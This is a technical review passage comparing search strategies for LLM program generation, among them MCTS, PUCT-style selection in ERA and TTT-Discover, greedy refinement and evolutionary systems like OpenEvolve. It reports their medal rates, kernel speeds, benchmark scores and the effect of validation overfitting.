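Toledo and colleagues found that a better choice of final program would have helped far more than MCTS did. The agents submit the program with the highest validation score, but a separate test set decides the medals. Choosing the final program by its test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 11.6 percentage points. Real agents can't do this because the test scores are hidden, but the result shows that the agents had often found a medal-winning program and failed to submit it.

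Using the test score at every step of the search raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for MCTS, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 15 for greedy search with the new operators. Using the test score only to choose the final program gave the whole benefit for MCTS and evolutionary search, but a little over 60% of it for greedy search. This suggests that misleading validation scores also misdirected the greedy search itself.

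One remedy is to submit several programs. Taking the best test result among the three programs with the highest validation scores improved performance by about 10%. This works only if the user can try all three, as some competitions allow.

Longer searches made overfitting worse. In a separate 90-hour experiment, MCTS and greedy search improved at a similar rate for about 50 hours. After that, the medal rate for MCTS fell while its validation scores kept rising. Greedy search reached a medal rate of about 53% before it also declined. A graded score lets a search continue for much longer than a few public tests would, but the later gains may come from overfitting.

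### Google's search for scientific software

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. It searches over complete programs for tasks with a numerical score, such as forecasting hospital admissions. At each step it picks one program from anywhere in the tree, shows the language model that program and its score, and asks for a better version. It picks the program *u* with the highest value of

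rank(u) + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + V(u))

Here *n* is the number of programs in the tree, V(u) is the number of programs made up of *u* and all its descendants, and N is the sum of V(u) over the whole tree. The prior, 1/n, is the same for every program. Aygün and colleagues tuned *c* on Kaggle competitions and settled on 1.

Using ranks removes the need to match the bonus to the scale of the scores, since the same constant works for errors in the hundreds and accuracies below 1. But a large improvement can move a program up by only one place, the same as a tiny one.

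The search becomes greedier as the tree grows. Suppose the ranks run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and programs are on average five levels deep, counting the root as the first level. In a tree of 100 programs, a new program gets a bonus of about 0.11, so it can be chosen ahead of a heavily revised leader if it ranks within about ten places of the leader. In a tree of 1,000 programs, the bonus is about 0.035, so a new program must rank in roughly the top 3.5% to be chosen ahead of the leader.

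The rule looks like PUCT, but ERA lacks much of the usual MCTS procedure. It doesn't descend from the root, and backup updates only the visit counts, so a program's score doesn't depend on how well its revisions do. Aygün and colleagues say this makes ERA closer to a bandit over all the programs than to MCTS.

One experiment compared 128 programs from ERA with the best of 1,000 independent samples on two tasks. The first was to combine single-cell gene data from different laboratories, where higher scores are better. The second was to forecast flu, where lower scores are better.

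| Model | Cell data, sampling | Cell data, ERA | Flu, sampling | Flu, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of ten comparisons. Scores typically vary between experiments by about 0.01 on the cell data and about 1 on flu, so both Claude results and GPT-5's result on the cell data are effectively ties. The improvement was largest with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the table, so the benefit didn't disappear with a stronger model.

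This is stronger evidence for search than most comparisons on pass-or-fail tasks. The two methods would have used the same number of tokens only if each ERA program used nearly eight times as many tokens as an independent sample. That seems unlikely, because ERA adds just one earlier program and its results to the prompt. However, each figure is the best of three experiments on the validation data that guided the search, so some of the gain could be overfitting. The results show that building on earlier programs helps, but without a greedy search for comparison, they don't show whether ERA's selection rule does.

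ERA's best results also depended on ideas from outside the search. For the cell data, Aygün and colleagues ran 87 searches, most with a prompt describing a different method or combination of methods. Forty of the searches produced programs that beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best search improved on the top published score by 14%, after its 429th attempt combined two existing methods. Overfitting is a smaller concern here because the searches used a different dataset from the leaderboard.

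### GPU kernels and training during the search

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which combines search with further training of the language model. For a single problem, it generates 50 batches of 512 programs, or 25,600 in total, and uses the programs' scores to update the model's weights between batches. This costs about $500. The training gives extra weight to the highest-scoring programs because the goal is one excellent program rather than a good average.

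To choose the programs it will revise next, TTT-Discover ranks each earlier program *s* by

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Unlike ERA, TTT-Discover sets a program's value, Q(s), to the best score among the programs generated directly from *s*, or to the score of *s* itself if the search hasn't tried revising it. The prior P(s) is higher for programs that rank higher, n(s) is the number of times the search has expanded *s* or its descendants, and T is the total number of expansions.

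The most informative experiment concerns a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The kernel performs an operation called TriMul, which is part of the protein-structure system AlphaFold. A kernel's score depends on its speed, and one that fails the correctness checks gets zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the system while keeping the number of generated programs the same:

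| Training during the search | Starting point for new programs | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Always from scratch | 5,352 |
| Yes | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| No | Earlier programs, chosen by PUCT | 2,061 |
| Yes | Earlier programs, chosen mostly greedily | 1,329 |
| Yes | Earlier programs, chosen by PUCT | 1,203 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Building on earlier programs made the kernel 2.6 times as fast even without training, while training alone had almost no effect. Combining the two worked much better than using either one.

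The choice of selection rule had a much smaller effect. The kernel found with PUCT took 9.5% less time than the one found with a mostly greedy rule that chose at random 10% of the time. Each result comes from one run, and the greedy run benefited from a lucky early kernel, so the difference between the rules is uncertain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also didn't test the greedy rule without training.

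The system measured speed only on H100 processors, but its kernels were also fast on the older A100, where the best took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On another kernel task, the system did no better than the best human entry.

The advantage over sampling varied by problem. On a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős, 25,600 independent samples beat the result published for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system. TTT-Discover did better still, but it cost more in total than the samples because it also had to train the model. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that training stopped helping after one or two steps on its own code tasks, with a total budget of 320 programs. It suggests that long training is worthwhile mainly when good scores are rare.

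Later kernel systems use different parts of this design. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) keeps the PUCT search but drops the training. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest improvements and has a larger, unchanged model write the code. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses standard UCT with mean backup.

### Greedy search, refinement and evolution

Several studies from 2026 included baselines that build on earlier programs without a tree search. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, started with a greedy search that always revises the best program found so far, then added the parts of two larger systems one at a time. The two systems were the search from TTT-Discover, without its training, and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve keeps an archive of varied programs and shows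 the model several of them at once.

One study tested 30 versions of search with four models on three mathematical problems, generating more than 3.1 million programs. For each combination of model and problem, every version had the same number of programs per run. None was reliably better than greedy search across the 12 combinations. The best was greedy search with a random choice 20% of the time, but its lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of versions tested. Complete OpenEvolve-style systems ranked lowest.

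UCT and PUCT did help in some cases, especially on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared evolutionary search with independent sampling at equal numbers of tokens. Evolution led by 23% to 28% on the Heilbronn problem, but in all 12 other comparisons, covering four tasks, it led by 5% or less or fell slightly behind. They attribute the larger lead to the Heilbronn problem allowing a long series of improvements, each made by editing an already good program.

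In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared tree search and evolution on 40 programming contests with graded scores. Each method got 600,000 tokens per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6, including tokens for calls that didn't produce a program. The simplest method that revised its programs was independent refinement, which writes a program, revises it over a few turns using the test results, and then starts again from scratch.

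| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 53 | 1,563 |
| AB-MCTS | 70 | 1,562 |
| OpenEvolve | 26 | 1,362 |

AB-MCTS beat OpenEvolve by 200 points but only tied with independent refinement. Under a second set of scoring rules, it was 41 points behind. Its trees had an average depth of only 0.8, so it mostly wrote new programs and revised them once or twice. OpenEvolve tested fewer programs because its prompts include material from its archive, which uses up tokens.

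In a separate set of runs with fewer public test cases, independent refinement beat best-of-N sampling by 133 points at equal cost, even though sampling tested almost twice as many programs. Revision therefore helped, but using a tree to choose which programs to revise added no measurable benefit.

### When exploration pays

Greedy search does well when many small changes improve the score, and poorly when nearly all of them fail. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. All the agents used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, so they differed mainly in how they chose what to try.

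Autoresearch, a greedy agent, had an average improvement of 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of the best tree-search agent, The AI Scientist v2. OpenEvolve scored 0.151. The MCTS agent from Toledo and colleagues tied for last at 0.132. Losing its own editing tools may have lowered its score, and 100 experiments allow few expansions when the search normally writes five revisions at each one.

Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where improvements were common but sixth where they were rare. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts greedily and explores several branches once progress stalls. Its average improvement of 0.208 was the highest of any agent, but they designed it after seeing the other agents' results on the same tasks.

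Gupta and colleagues also had some success adapting the search as it runs. Their best method started 12 partial runs with different search strategies and repeatedly dropped the weakest until only one was left. With the same total number of programs as five full greedy runs, it raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%.
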